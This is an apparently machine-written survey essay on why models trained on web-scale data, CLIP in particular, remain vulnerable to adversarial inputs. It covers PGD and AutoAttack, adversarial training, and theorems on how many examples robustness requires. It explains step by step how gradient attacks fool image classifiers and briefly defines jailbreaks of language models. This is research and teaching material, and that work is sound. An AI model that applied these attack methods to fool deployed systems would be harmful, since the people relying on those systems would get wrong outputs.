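# Why models pretrained on web-scale data remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs

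## The fragility, and the claim that it comes from too little data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. Researchers first reported them for deep image classifiers in 2013. Those classifiers had learned from between tens of thousands and about a million labelled pictures, and a natural guess was that they had seen too few. Image models now learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, and language models from trillions of words, but attackers still make both fail. The guess covers two claims, and the failure of today's models is evidence against only one of them.

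CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in January 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. About a week later, Stanislav Fort described an attack on it in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*. Without extra training, CLIP correctly classified 87.37% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, frog and so on). Fort then took a picture of an airplane and adjusted its pixels in small steps, usually fewer than a hundred, until CLIP classified it as a frog. The picture still looked like an airplane. When "toad" replaced "frog" in the list of possible answers, CLIP classified the same altered picture as a toad, so the mistake did not depend on the word "frog".

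Two months later, Fort made the task easier in *Pixels still beat text*. CLIP responds to writing in a picture, so Fort pasted the handwritten name of the correct class onto every test image, and CLIP classified all 10,000 correctly. Pixel changes that Fort calls imperceptibly small flipped its answers as easily as before, so perfect accuracy on the unattacked images gave no visible protection. Neither post measures how large the changes were or how often the attack failed. They show that adversarial images exist and are easy to find, but any more exact claim needs some definitions.

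### Measuring an attack

The change to the image is called the adversarial perturbation, and the perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change a test allows. Most work on images measures size in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 4/255 means that no value moves by more than 4 steps, though every value may move. Let fₖ(x) be a model's score for class k on image x, and let y be the right class. Then z is an adversarial image for x if the class with the highest score fₖ(z) differs from y and ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε. The radius is a crude proxy for whether a person would notice the change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), whose attack and training methods became standard, left fuller measures of visual similarity to later work.

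A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker either works from the model's outputs alone or prepares a perturbation on a substitute model, hoping it will also fool the target.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that the attack makes wrong. If a model has 80% clean accuracy and an attack has a 90% success rate against it, the model's robust accuracy is 8%.

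The standard white-box attack on images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It leaves the weights alone and works on the image:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and its gradient with respect to the pixels. For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
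3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Wherever a value has ended up more than ε from its original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, for as many rounds as the attacker can afford.

With Π for the pull-back and θ for the weights, each step is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))). The attack increases the loss; the "descent" in the name refers to the loss with its sign reversed. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, so a pixel value that starts from the original and moves in the same direction each time reaches the limit at the fourth step. Fort's attack on CLIP is similar, but it lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, such as "frog", whereas plain PGD raises the loss for the right one.

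A failed attack proves little, because it may have missed a perturbation that works. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single full-size gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Under a black-box attack, which used perturbations prepared on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, its accuracy was 86.0%, so that test alone would have made the network seem almost fully robust.

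PGD itself can be too weak an attack, and so overstate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace some of its failures to the fixed step size and others to the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is −log p for the probability p that the model gives to the right class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, restored the gradient and lowered the measured robustness. Earlier, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless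 to an attacker, a protection that other attacks can get around.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

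Robust accuracy can also be bounded from below. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use networks whose outputs never move further than their inputs do, measured in the ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance). If the score for the right class leads every other score by more than √2 times the radius, no perturbation within the radius can change the answer. The share of test images with such a lead is therefore a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy. This guarantee needs a specially built network, though, so for a model like CLIP the usual evidence is the upper bound from an attack.

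### How the models learn

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the worst loss anywhere within the radius:

- **Ordinary training:** minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x, y).
- **Adversarial training:** minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

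When ε is zero, the second objective is the same as the first. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. Each training step attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With seven steps of PGD per update, this takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with captions. The model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. The training loss is low when each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch. Training went through the dataset 32 times, so the model processed almost 13 billion images, counting repeats, and none of them had been altered to simulate an attack.

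To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a frog". CLIP chooses the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector, meaning the smallest angle between them. This requires no training on the task at hand, so it is called zero-shot classification. It is also vulnerable to PGD. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) treats the similarities as class scores, which lets standard attacks on image classifiers apply unchanged.

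Pretraining a language model is also ordinary training. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives each actual next token, averaged over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text, so developers add safety training. They fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and use reinforcement learning to reward responses that people or other models rate as acceptable.

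A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The definitions used for images fit jailbreaks badly because text has no colour values to adjust slightly, and so no natural radius, and because many jailbreaks are long and plainly visible. It is also unclear which data to count. Models learn to refuse from safety training, whose examples are a tiny fraction of their training data, so a jailbreak may be stronger evidence of a shortage of safety examples than of a shortage in the trillions of tokens used for pretraining.

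### Two versions of the data-scarcity account

The data-scarcity account holds that models are fragile because robustness needs more examples than they got. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues developed this account in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). They adversarially trained a large network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and it learned to classify nearly all of them correctly even under attack. On test images, its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower, while its clean accuracy was still about 87%. The network had overfitted, and the overfitting mostly affected its robustness. On MNIST, a much simpler set of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave a robust accuracy of around 90%, with only a small gap between training and test.

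The usual remedy for overfitting is more data. Schmidt and colleagues proposed that robust classification has a larger sample complexity than ordinary classification, meaning that it takes more training examples to reach a given accuracy. They proved this for a toy problem with two Gaussian clouds of points. For real images, they claimed only that the need for more data explains the difficulty of robust training "at least partially". In this robust-training version of the account, adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training before its results carry over to new inputs.

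Later work broadly agrees. Prach and Lampert call the amount of training data the main factor in robust performance on the small image sets they tested. They mostly used their own networks with robustness guarantees instead of adversarial training. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* and also concluded that training a robust model takes more samples than training a merely accurate one. They add that most of the formal results rest on very simple artificial distributions.

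The discussion so far concerns what robustness requires. The plain-data version of the claim adds that data is sufficient, so that an ordinarily trained model will become robust if it sees enough unaltered examples, with no attacker in the training loop. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) argue that a model's decision boundary differs from the true one because the model saw only a sample, that adversarial examples lie in the strip between the two boundaries, and that more data narrows the strip. They tested the idea by ordinary training on growing portions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), adding artificial images from a generative model when the real ones ran out. As the data grew, the share of attacks that the models withstood first fell, then rose to nearly 100%.

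That would be strong evidence if the attacks were strong, but there is reason to doubt that they were. Sun and colleagues noticed that the gradients vanished as the data grew, because the models had become almost certain of their answers. They took this for real robustness because they had added no defence that could hide a gradient. But Croce and Hein later described how very confident answers can make an attack fail even without such a defence. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which Sun and colleagues also ran, is less exposed to this problem because its loss uses the raw scores, and under that attack the upturn came later. Some of the improvement may be real, but it is hard to tell how much without rerunning the experiment with something like AutoAttack.

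The plain-data version also has a problem in principle, which Schmidt and colleagues trace to the fact that adversarial images can make up a negligible share of naturally occurring images. A model can therefore be very accurate on average even if almost every image it classifies correctly has an adversarial image close to it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and more data makes the estimate of that average more exact, but the objective has no term for these nearby adversarial images.

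If the plain-data version of the claim is right, a model pretrained on billions of unaltered examples should be robust, or at least its robust accuracy should rise towards its clean accuracy as the pretraining data grows. CLIP was trained on thousands of times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains, yet Schlarmann and colleagues describe the original model as completely non-robust. In September 2026, *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) still took CLIP's weakness against imperceptible perturbations as the starting point for a new defence.

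CLIP's failure counts to some degree against the claim that the fragility comes from too little data, though it doesn't rule out that 400 million examples are still too few. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the upturn came earliest on MNIST and latest on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three sets, so for full-size photographs of everything on the internet it might lie beyond 400 million. But if defenders of the claim keep moving the threshold past the largest data set so far, the claim can no longer be used to predict anything about the models that people actually build.

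The robust-training version of the claim is about adversarially trained models, so the fragility of an ordinarily trained model, such as CLIP as OpenAI released it, doesn't test it, however many examples the model learned from. A test would require training a model adversarially on a comparable number of images. If this version is right, the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images should shrink as the data grows. A gap that didn't shrink would be evidence against it.

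### Other explanations

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible explanations for adversarial vulnerability and treat them as mutually exclusive: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data suffice but the computation is intractable, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They argue that the cause is intractable computation rather than a shortage of data. Human vision is evidence that a robust classifier can exist, since it is accurate and hard to fool with tiny changes.

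Mądry and colleagues stress the size of the network, because a boundary that stays some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes. An older theory, from Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015, is that networks respond almost linearly to each pixel, so thousands of tiny changes add up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes at least part of the fragility to interference between features, which occurs because networks represent more features than they have neurons. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), the problem is that the set of inputs a network assigns to a single concept has far too many dimensions.

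The best-known rival explanation is probably the theory of non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) summarises it as the view that models rely on patterns that predict the label well on clean data but do not survive a small perturbation. Prach and Lampert found something similar in CIFAR-10. They kept only the directions that carry a tiny part of the variation in the images, so faint that a small perturbation could swamp them, and ordinary classifiers still did well. This theory is compatible with the robust-training version of the data claim, and may even explain why that version holds, if the sturdier patterns that remain take more examples to learn. But it counts against the plain-data version, because a faint pattern that really does predict the label will still predict it in the next billion unaltered images,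 and ordinary training will keep using it.

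## Theorems on how many examples robustness requires

Schmidt and colleagues (2018) analysed a pair of Gaussian clouds, the simplest setting in which anyone has proved a theorem about the data-scarcity account. Both versions of the account are true in this setting. A robust classifier needs many more examples than a merely accurate one, and an ordinary learning rule becomes robust once it has enough unaltered examples, without adversarial training. Photographs differ from Gaussian clouds in ways that affect both results, and the proofs make it fairly clear what those differences are.

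### Two Gaussian clouds

An input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The positive class is centred at a vector θ and the negative class at −θ. Each example is its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The length of θ is √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, while σ is a small constant c times the fourth root of d. As d grows, the noise in each coordinate becomes much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine many coordinates.

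The learning rule multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results over all n examples to get a vector of weights w. To classify a new input, the classifier multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products and takes the sign.

Multiplying each example by its label gives θ plus noise, and averaging n of these products divides the noise by √n. The classifier is right when its score y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. The signals in w and x contribute θ·θ = d to this score. When n is small, the largest random term is the product of the noise in w and the noise in x, which has a typical size of σ²√(d/n) = c²d/√n. For a small c, this is well below d even when n is 1, so a single labelled example is enough for an error rate under 1%.

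An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε does best by moving each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. After one example the weights are mostly noise. The noise nearly cancels out when the classifier adds up its evidence on an unaltered input, but not in the ℓ1 norm, where every weight counts as positive. With n examples each weight has a size of about σ/√n, so the attack lowers the score by roughly εdσ/√n, which exceeds the original score of d whenever n is below ε²σ², or c²ε²√d. Further examples shrink the noise and weaken the attack, until the weights are close to θ and the attack can remove no more than about εd from a score of d.

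Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for any ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, the averaging rule has an error rate of at most 1% under attack once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. One example is enough for clean accuracy, and when ε is below this range, it is also enough for robustness. At a fixed ε within the range, the number of examples sufficient for robustness grows with √d.

This rule averages unaltered examples and never simulates an attack. The plain-data version of the claim is true in this simple setting because θ, the weight vector that gives the best clean accuracy, is also robust, so a rule that approaches θ approaches robustness. This reasoning fails if the most accurate weights rely on faint patterns like those that Prach and Lampert found in CIFAR-10. A neural network trained by gradient descent also need not learn the average, and later theorems deal with which rule it learns instead.

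### Why no other method does much better

The averaging rule might use more examples than necessary, so Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number needed by any learning method, including adversarial training of any network. In the proof, they draw θ from a standard Gaussian.

1. After n examples, all that the data reveal about θ is a probability distribution over its possible values. This distribution is Gaussian, and its mean m is the average from the previous rule, shrunk somewhat towards zero.
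2. As far as anyone can tell from the data, the next positive example comes from a Gaussian cloud around m, and the next negative example from an equally wide cloud around −m.
3. The attacker subtracts m from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Both clouds now have their centre at zero and are identical, so no classifier can do better than a coin toss.
4. The attacker may do this as long as no coordinate of m is larger than ε. When n is well below σ², the coordinates of m are about √n/σ in size, and the largest of the d coordinates is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log d).

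Any method therefore fails if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, which is within a logarithmic factor of what the averaging rule needs. The same perturbation m works against every classifier trained on those examples and for every input of a class. This is a simplified version of a black-box attack prepared on a substitute model. Moving the class centre by m has the same effect as altering each input by m, so the bound also covers a change in the test data as a whole, provided that someone chooses the worst change.

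### Data that are nearly black and white

The √d gap does not arise for every distribution. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of θ and of each input is +1 or −1. Each input coordinate matches the corresponding coordinate of its class centre with probability ½ + τ, where τ is on the order of d^(−1/4). One example again suffices for clean accuracy. Linear classifiers, which take the sign of a weighted sum, again need on the order of √d examples (ignoring logarithms) to be robust, and no number of examples makes them robust to an ε much above 3τ.

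But a slightly non-linear classifier can first round every coordinate to +1 or −1. Rounding removes any change smaller than 1, so the one example that was enough for accuracy is also enough for robustness to every ε below 1. Two problems that are equally easy to learn for ordinary accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of data for robustness.

Thresholding works on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a small network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed far fewer images to reach a given robust accuracy. At a perturbation radius of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, this layer alone brought robustness close to the best then published. It made no noticeable difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

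For data without such a shortcut, the experiments agree qualitatively with the Gaussian model. The overfitting on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy on test images was 47%, is the kind of failure the model predicts when there are too few examples. Schmidt and colleagues ran a better test on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They trained on random subsets of increasing size and, for each size and attack radius, recorded the best accuracy over several networks and training radii. Clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did. The robust networks in these comparisons came mostly from adversarial training, so the results support the robust-training version but don't test the plain-data version.

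### The arithmetic at web scale

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 colour values, so √d is about 388. The standard ImageNet training set, with 1.28 million labelled photographs, is enough for good clean accuracy. CLIP's training set of 400 million images is about 310 times as large, and a set of 22 billion would be about 17,000 times as large.

If robustness on photographs took exactly √d times as many examples as accuracy, it would require about 500 million. CLIP would fall slightly short of that, and a model trained on 22 billion images would have more than 40 times what it needed. If that model were still fragile, the plain-data version would look refuted.

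The theorem establishes how the required number of examples grows with d, but leaves the number at any given d very uncertain, even for Gaussian clouds. When σ is at most 1/32 of the fourth root of d, Schmidt and colleagues prove that 64ε²√d examples suffice, which is about 1,550 at the dimension of these images with ε at ¼. Their lower bound for the same case, with its constants filled in, is less than one example. The radius also needs converting, and the requirement depends on its square. In the model, ε is measured against class centres whose coordinates are about 1, and nobody knows what 4/255 of the colour range amounts to on that scale. It could be a large ε, because the average picture of a frog and the average picture of an airplane may differ only slightly at any given pixel.

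Photographs don't form two Gaussian clouds either. Frogs appear in every position and against every background, so the average frog picture is a blur, and one labelled photograph is far from enough to recognise frogs by averaging. Schmidt and colleagues name ways in which real images could escape their bound. The noise could be much smaller than in the model, or a learning method could have useful knowledge of images built in, as the convolutional layers of image networks do to some extent. On some other distributions, however, robust learning is far harder than on Gaussian clouds. The need for labels may be less of an obstacle, since later work closed much of the gap with unlabelled images. The arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out a shortage of data as the reason a model trained on billions of images is fragile, but that explanation requires a large hidden constant or a distribution much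 less favourable than the one in the theorem.

### Settings where more data widens a gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more training data can widen the difference in loss between an adversarially trained model and an ordinarily trained one on *unaltered* test inputs. This seems to contradict the data-scarcity account. The gap measures how much clean performance is lost in exchange for robustness, and more data is usually expected to narrow it.

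The analysis again uses Gaussian classes, with linear classifiers whose weights may not exceed a fixed size. When every coordinate of the positive class's centre equals μ and ε is below μ, the gap first grows with the number of examples and later shrinks towards zero. The growing phase lasts for a number of examples proportional to (σ/μ)² · log(1/(1 − ε/μ)), which grows without limit as ε approaches μ. If ε is above μ, the gap grows with every added example.

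The second case presumably does not apply to small perturbations of photographs, because people still recognise the pictures. In that case, the attacker's ε exceeds μ, so the attacker can push the centre of one class past the midpoint between the two, and no amount of data would make a classifier robust. With more data, ordinary training more reliably produces a model that uses every coordinate, while adversarial training more reliably produces one that does not rely on coordinates the attacker can reverse. The first case may well apply to images, and it means that an adversarially trained model can fall further behind on clean accuracy over some range of dataset sizes before it catches up.

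Chen and colleagues found related behaviour in linear regression with a single input variable. For inputs from a standard Gaussian, the gap kept widening with more data, even at ε = 0.05. For whole-number inputs with a mean of 6, it widened only when ε was above 6. They link the difference to spacing, since Gaussian inputs get closer together as their number grows, while distinct whole numbers are always at least 1 apart.

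The gap doesn't measure performance under attack, so none of this shows that extra data lowers robust accuracy or contradicts the robust-training version. The gap does suggest that clean accuracy is a poor guide to whether a robust model has had enough data.

### Distributions that need exponentially many examples

For some problems, the number of examples that robustness requires grows exponentially rather than by a modest factor of √d, and any web-scale dataset would be far too small.

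Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* that if an attacker may flip up to ρ bits of an input string, the number of examples needed for robust learning is at least exponential in ρ. This holds even for very simple rules, in which the correct answer is "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1.

An example with ρ = 10 shows why. Suppose the rule answers "yes" only when 20 particular bits out of a thousand are all set, and the inputs are random. Only about one input in a million meets this condition, so a learner with 10,000 examples has almost certainly seen only "no" answers, from which it can learn almost nothing about which 20 bits matter. A model that always answers "no" is right 99.9999% of the time. But more than half of all random inputs have at least ten of the 20 bits set, and the attacker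 can turn any of these into a "yes" input, which the model gets wrong, with ten flips or fewer. If the attacker may flip only about log n of the n bits, the exponential becomes a polynomial, and Gourdeau and colleagues show that a polynomial number of examples is then enough for this class of rules and some richer ones.

The altered input in this example has a new correct answer, and the attacker succeeds because the model doesn't give it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, call the measure of such failures error-region risk. The more common measure, corrupted-input risk, compares the model's answer with the label of the original input. They prove that, under error-region risk, a learner needs exponentially many examples even to find a flat boundary between two classes of Gaussian inputs, though a polynomial number is enough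 without an attacker.

Their proof uses the fact that in a high-dimensional Gaussian, almost every point lies fairly close to any region whose probability is not exponentially small. With fewer than exponentially many examples, some learned boundary is still slightly wrong, and the region where it is wrong has a small but not exponentially small probability. A perturbation that is small relative to the input's length can therefore move almost any input into that region.

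Diochnos and colleagues note that earlier work using corrupted-input risk had found only polynomial gaps. They also note that the two measures agree when small perturbations don't change the true label, as is normally the case for images. In the hard cases above, many inputs lie close to the true boundary. A photograph of an airplane differs by more than 4/255 from a photograph of a frog, so there is little reason to expect the exponential bounds to apply to ordinary image tests.

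*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves an exponential bound with a different argument. It considers any method that produces a smooth function, meaning one whose output cannot change quickly between neighbouring inputs. A ball in d dimensions has room for exponentially many points that are far enough apart for a smooth function to give them unrelated labels. If the labels are in fact unrelated and the training set includes fewer than half of the points, the method can only guess the labels of the rest. The bound holds for a worst-case distribution. With photographs, training images clearly do help a model label new ones, since otherwise its accuracy on unperturbed images would also be poor.

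### Smooth fits need more parameters

The theorems so far concern the number of examples robustness requires. In another line of work, model size matters at least as much, and extra data can make robustness harder to achieve.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of distance moved by its input. A small L guarantees robustness if the scores for different classes are well apart. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, L must be at least of the order of √(nd/p) for a model with p parameters that fits n noisily labelled examples of dimension d closely enough to memorise part of the noise. A model with just enough parameters to fit the data, about n, must therefore have a large L. Keeping L constant as n and d grow requires about nd parameters,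 d times as many.

In outline, the proof assumes that the labels are random and that the inputs have a property called isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant over almost all of them. The probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of reasonable size amounts to roughly e^p different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels.

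Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to real data, in what they call a highly speculative exercise. For MNIST they guess an effective dimension between 15 and 150, far below the 784 pixels, because images of digits vary in fewer ways than their pixels could. Under the law, a robust model would then need one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million, so the estimate is somewhat too high, though closer than one parameter per image. For ImageNet, which they count as 14 million images, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had between 100 million and a billion. They suggest that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because the networks are too small.

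By the same reasoning, a robust model trained on CLIP's 400 million images would need roughly 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters, if the effective dimension is unchanged. On this view, enlarging the dataset without enlarging the model makes robustness harder to reach. But the law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early avoids the law's conclusion, and that earlier experiments had found early stopping to help robustness.

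The factor d also depends on isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues drop that assumption and get a weaker bound of √(n/p), which leaves open whether about one parameter per example is enough. They also show that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), however many parameters a model has, and describe this as big data hurting robustness. The effect is tiny for real images. With CLIP's 400 million examples and 150,528 colour values, n^(1/d) is about 1.0001. Even with an effective dimension of 40, an estimate for ImageNet that Bubeck and Sellke cite, it rises only from 1.4 for ImageNet to 1.6 for CLIP's dataset.

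Mathematicians have kept extending the law. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a version for a broad family of losses, including the common ones for classification. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, shows that the law holds under weaker assumptions about the inputs, including some that let successive examples depend on each other. Peter also describes a 2026 counterpart for classifiers that fit every training label, in which the average distance from an input to the decision boundary is at most on the order of p/(n√d). For a model of fixed size, this bound again falls as training examples are added.

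Having enough parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but training may not find one. A 2023 analysis examined two simplified kinds of network. One becomes robust once it has about nd parameters, as the law allows. The other, in which training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the rest random, is not robust at any size.

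## Theory and synthetic experiments with abundant data

If a model would be just as fragile with unlimited data, a shortage of data can't explain its fragility. Real datasets are finite, but researchers can train a model on fresh examples drawn from a simple mathematical distribution for as long as they like, or prove what happens as the number of examples goes to infinity. In most of the settings studied in these ways, ordinary training still produces a fragile model. The exceptions help show when a shortage of ordinary data does explain fragility.

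### Rare errors close to almost every input

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lay on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, and the correct label depends only on a point's distance from the centre. The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. It trained for a million steps with 50 new points at each step, or 50 million points in all.

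The finished network classified 20 million new points without an error. Gilmer and colleagues still found errors using a version of PGD that moves the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so that the correct label never changes. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The average distance to an error levelled off at around 0.18 during training, and training on more new points did not increase it. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

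The number of dimensions matters because, in a high-dimensional space, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is the pole. Each coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere in n dimensions is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere. By a classical inequality, these errors are farthest from a typical point when they form a single round cap at one pole. The edge of a cap that covers a share μ of the surface is Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) standard deviations above the equator, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For any model, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

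This limit rises very slowly as the error rate falls. In 500 dimensions it is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, 0.21 for one in a million and 0.31 for one in a trillion. Gilmer and colleagues trained three kinds of network on datasets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the limit. More data did make these networks more robust, but only by lowering the error rate, which is a very inefficient way to increase the distance.

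One of the three kinds of network, the "quadratic network", had no adversarial examples once it was trained on enough data. It squares its hidden activations and adds them up, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes. Each axis has a coefficient, and the network classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, and its estimated error rate was around 10⁻²⁰. But 325 of the coefficients were outside the range, so adversarial examples existed. The errors in the coefficients cancel out on a typical point, but an attacker can pick a direction in which they don't. When the network was trained on fresh points throughout, all 500 coefficients ended up in the range and no adversarial examples remained.

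This depends heavily on the details of training. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network from a perfect solution and continued with ordinary training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Training to reduce the average loss had moved the network away from its robust starting point.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a different method that is provably robust on the spheres. The method links any two points closer than a threshold slightly above √2. Random points on the inner sphere are nearly all about √2 apart, so they form one dense group, while points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart and stay isolated. The data therefore contain enough information for a robust classifier, but whether training finds one depends on the method.

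The same geometry probably doesn't explain the fragility of image models. Gilmer and colleagues built an artificial set of errors for MNIST that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So a network could be about five times as robust as that one without being any more accurate. Unlike a sphere, MNIST varies a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest, and errors can be far away along the directions of large variation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

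### Patterns that predict the label but flip easily

On the spheres, an adversarial example is a rare mistake that happens to lie close to a correctly classified point. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial examples for images arise from patterns that a model should use if accuracy is the only goal.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker perturbs every input in the most damaging way allowed. Features that are useful but not robust are fragile. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so more data of the same kind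 won't stop a network from relying on them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by changing the training images but not the training method. They first adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they then took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network's last hidden layer as the first image did. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. In these new images, the features that the robust network uses still predict the label, while other features mostly don't, because they come from an unrelated picture. They then trained a new network on the new images in the ordinary way and tested it on the normal test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one.

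| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered through a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

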